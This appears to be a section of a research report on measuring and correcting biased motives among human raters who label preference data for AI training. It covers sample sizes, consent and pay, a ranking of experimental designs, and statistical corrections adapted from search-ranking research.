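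Repeated ratings would be useful even without a test of memory, because they measure noise. Developers could look for repeated ratings in existing records, but few researchers report them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported whether annotators gave the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two feedback datasets leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such a lean would not prove a motive, because raters who form an opinion on the spot could produce it by responding to the wording of the question.

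### How many judgments an experiment needs

An experiment with too few judgments could miss a real motive. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. If about half of raters choose A, and researchers use the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of judgments needed in each of two groups is roughly

*n* = 3.92 / *d*²

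where *d* is the difference between the groups as a proportion. For a 9-point difference, *d* is 0.09 and *n* is 484, or about 500. For a 3-point difference, *n* is about 4,400. Both sizes are plausible, given the gaps that Thaler found on political topics.

The formula treats every judgment as independent, but one rater's judgments tend to resemble one another. Suppose each rater makes 20 judgments with the same kind of stake throughout, and lasting differences between raters account for 5% of the variation in choices. The required number of judgments then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so each group would need about 940 judgments from 47 raters to detect a 9-point difference. Drawing a new stake for each comparison avoids most of this increase, because each rater's habits then affect both groups of judgments. Raters may still differ in how strongly a stake affects them, so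 many raters are better than many judgments from a few. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer collected 2,000 codings from ten coders, which is too few coders to show how coders in general behave.

Noise further raises the number of judgments needed. If people have a 20% chance of choosing the wrong side by mistake each time, they will agree with themselves 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. On this simple model, a 9-point difference in what people favour would appear as 5.4 points in their choices, and detecting it would take about 1,350 judgments per group.

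Testing whether a second feature changes the effect of a stake takes many more judgments. Suppose researchers want to know whether a larger bonus, or learning about the stake later, cuts a 9-point gap to 4.5 points. They need four groups with about 3,900 judgments in each, or about 15,500 in total, which is 16 times as many as they would need to detect the original gap.

The payments could be modest. Nahar and colleagues paid $4 for rating 32 comments, or 12.5 cents each. At that rate, two groups of 484 judgments would cost about $120 and two groups of 4,400 about $1,100. A 50-cent prize that raters win half the time would add 25 cents per judgment. Comparing long AI answers would take more time and cost more, and paying experts to establish the right answers would add to the cost.

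### Consent and pay

Rules for research with human participants cover much of what such an experiment would involve. The checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, includes questions on whether researchers disclosed any risks to participants and obtained ethical approval, as reproduced in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026). The conference's code of ethics requires researchers to pay data workers at least the minimum wage of the country where the data collector is based. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises getting people's consent and telling them how their data will be used, and suggests following ethics-board practice even where no board has authority. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) reports submitting even a simple annotation survey to an ethics board, which found it exempt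 from full review.

These are general rules, and applying them to assigned stakes takes some judgment. A reasonable proposal is to guarantee raters fair pay and let stakes only add to it, so that bad luck never reduces that pay. Raters should know before they agree that some tasks carry randomly assigned prizes, and should be able to decline those tasks without losing other work.

False labels need more care. Nahar and colleagues told participants afterwards who had really written the comments. Such a debriefing works in a single study, but raters who work for a developer for months would learn to distrust every label. True labels avoid this problem. If two organisations have endorsed an answer, the computer can choose which one to mention, as Little and Nunnari did with politicians.

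### Ranking the designs

The table lists the designs from most to least useful for detecting motives in feedback data. The order is a judgment, because no single experiment has compared them.

| Design | Assigns the motive at random? | Needs a known right answer? | Works on existing records? | Main cost | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay or authorship tied to one answer | Yes | Yes for pay, no for authorship | No | Prizes and fact-checking, or editing time | Small prizes may have no effect, and authors know their own answer better |
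| 2. Swapped or neutral labels | Assigns the label, not the loyalty | Only to tell errors from tastes | Only if labels already varied by chance | Writing matched items | Labels can carry honest information |
| 3. Interest revealed early or late | Yes, along with its timing | Yes, if the interest is pay | No | Many more judgments | Raters may rethink the evidence once they learn their stake |
| 4. Accuracy bonus | No, unless combined with a stake | Yes | No | Bonuses and fact-checking | A biased answer key rewards biased raters |
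| 5. Uninformative messages | No, it assigns which message is welcome | Yes, a number | No | A separate task | Raters may misunderstand the sources |
| 6. Delayed rating or recall | No, unless combined with a stake | Only for recall of a fact-check | Yes, for measuring noise | A second session, with dropouts | Noise and guessing look like forgetting |
| 7. Priced fact-check | No, unless combined with authorship | Yes | No | A separate task, with few avoiders | Laziness looks like dread |

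Assigned pay ranks first because it gives the clearest evidence of a motive, though the motive is artificial. Swapped labels rank second. Their evidence is less clear, but they use loyalties that raters already have, and researchers have shown that the procedure works on pairwise choices. Each design makes up for the other's weakness, so a developer would learn more from running both than from doubling the size of either.

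Varying the timing is worthwhile only after a stake has produced a clear gap, since otherwise there is no gap for the timing to change. Bonuses rank fourth as a test of motives, although they may be the best way to reduce carelessness. Thaler's messages would rank higher in a study of the raters, but they are too far from the ordinary task to reveal much about a set of ratings. The last two designs depend on behaviour that has many other causes.

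### Correcting the rest of the data

A developer could run an experiment on a small share of comparisons and use the result to correct the others, as search engines can do with clicks. People click on the first search result partly because it comes first. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains that if engineers shuffle the results for some searches, the average relevance is the same at every position, so differences in clicks show the effect of position. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses such an estimate to reweight ordinary clicks, and suggests that the method could also correct for other biases, such as misplaced trust. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that estimates of position bias improved an online marketplace's ranking.

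One proposal is to correct labels in a similar way. Suppose raters see which of two organisations endorsed each answer, and favour one of them. In 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons, a computer assigns the endorsements at random. In those comparisons, the answers assigned to each organisation are equally good on average, but raters choose the one with the favoured endorsement 58% of the time. If all the pairs are alike, that endorsement adds the natural logarithm of 58/42, or 0.32, to the log odds that raters choose an answer.

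In the other 95,000 comparisons, raters choose answers with the favoured endorsement 65% of the time, or log odds of 0.62. Subtracting 0.32 leaves 0.30, or 57%. Those answers still seem better, but by about half as much as before the subtraction. The developer could include the 0.32 as a separate term when fitting the preference model, then leave it out when scoring new answers.

Existing records may contain some of the necessary variation. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) finds that deliberately swapping search results uses data inefficiently. It instead uses cases where different ranking systems had already put the same result in different places. A developer that changed how it displayed authors' names could look for pairs that raters judged both before and after the change, though other things may have changed at the same time.

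The correction fails if the experiment measures something other than the motive. The 0.32 includes any honest trust in the favoured organisation, so if its endorsements do go to better answers, subtracting the whole amount discards useful information. Assigned pay isolates a motive more cleanly, but ordinary raters don't receive it. Their political wishes may be stronger or weaker than a wish for 50 cents, so the estimate from paid stakes can't simply replace the motive term in their choices.

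The correction also fails if the experiment covers different people or topics from the remaining data. Suppose the favoured endorsement adds 0.6 to the log odds for strong partisans and 0.1 for everyone else. If 20% of the raters in the experiment are strong partisans, the average effect is 0.2. If they make up 60% of raters in the remaining data, the average there is 0.4, so a correction of 0.2 removes only half of the bias. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) includes this problem in its tests by drawing the randomised sample from a different population than the main data.

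Estimating the effect separately for each group would help, but *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) points out that randomised data are often too small for this. If the 5,000 comparisons were split evenly into ten groups, each group would have only 250 for each of the two ways to assign the endorsements. The developer could then reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points or more within a group.

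Statistical models can use the larger dataset to improve estimates from a small experiment. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) shows how a limited experiment can correct a model trained on a large set of observations, even when the two datasets don't fully overlap. The proof holds only under stated conditions, and a developer would have to check whether rating data meet them. *ABC-Align* (2026) tests a related approach to AI training using simulated preferences, where the researchers decide how far the biased labels depart from the true ones. With real raters, nobody knows the size or direction of the bias in advance.

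Even a good correction applies only to averages. It can lower the score of a kind of answer that raters wanted to be right, but it can't show whether a particular rater chose an answer for that reason. The correction also requires some comparisons in which the motive is absent or reversed. If all the raters want the developer's product to succeed because their jobs depend on it, the experiment has no group without that motive. Hiding which company made each answer would help only when raters compare the developer's answers with a competitor's.
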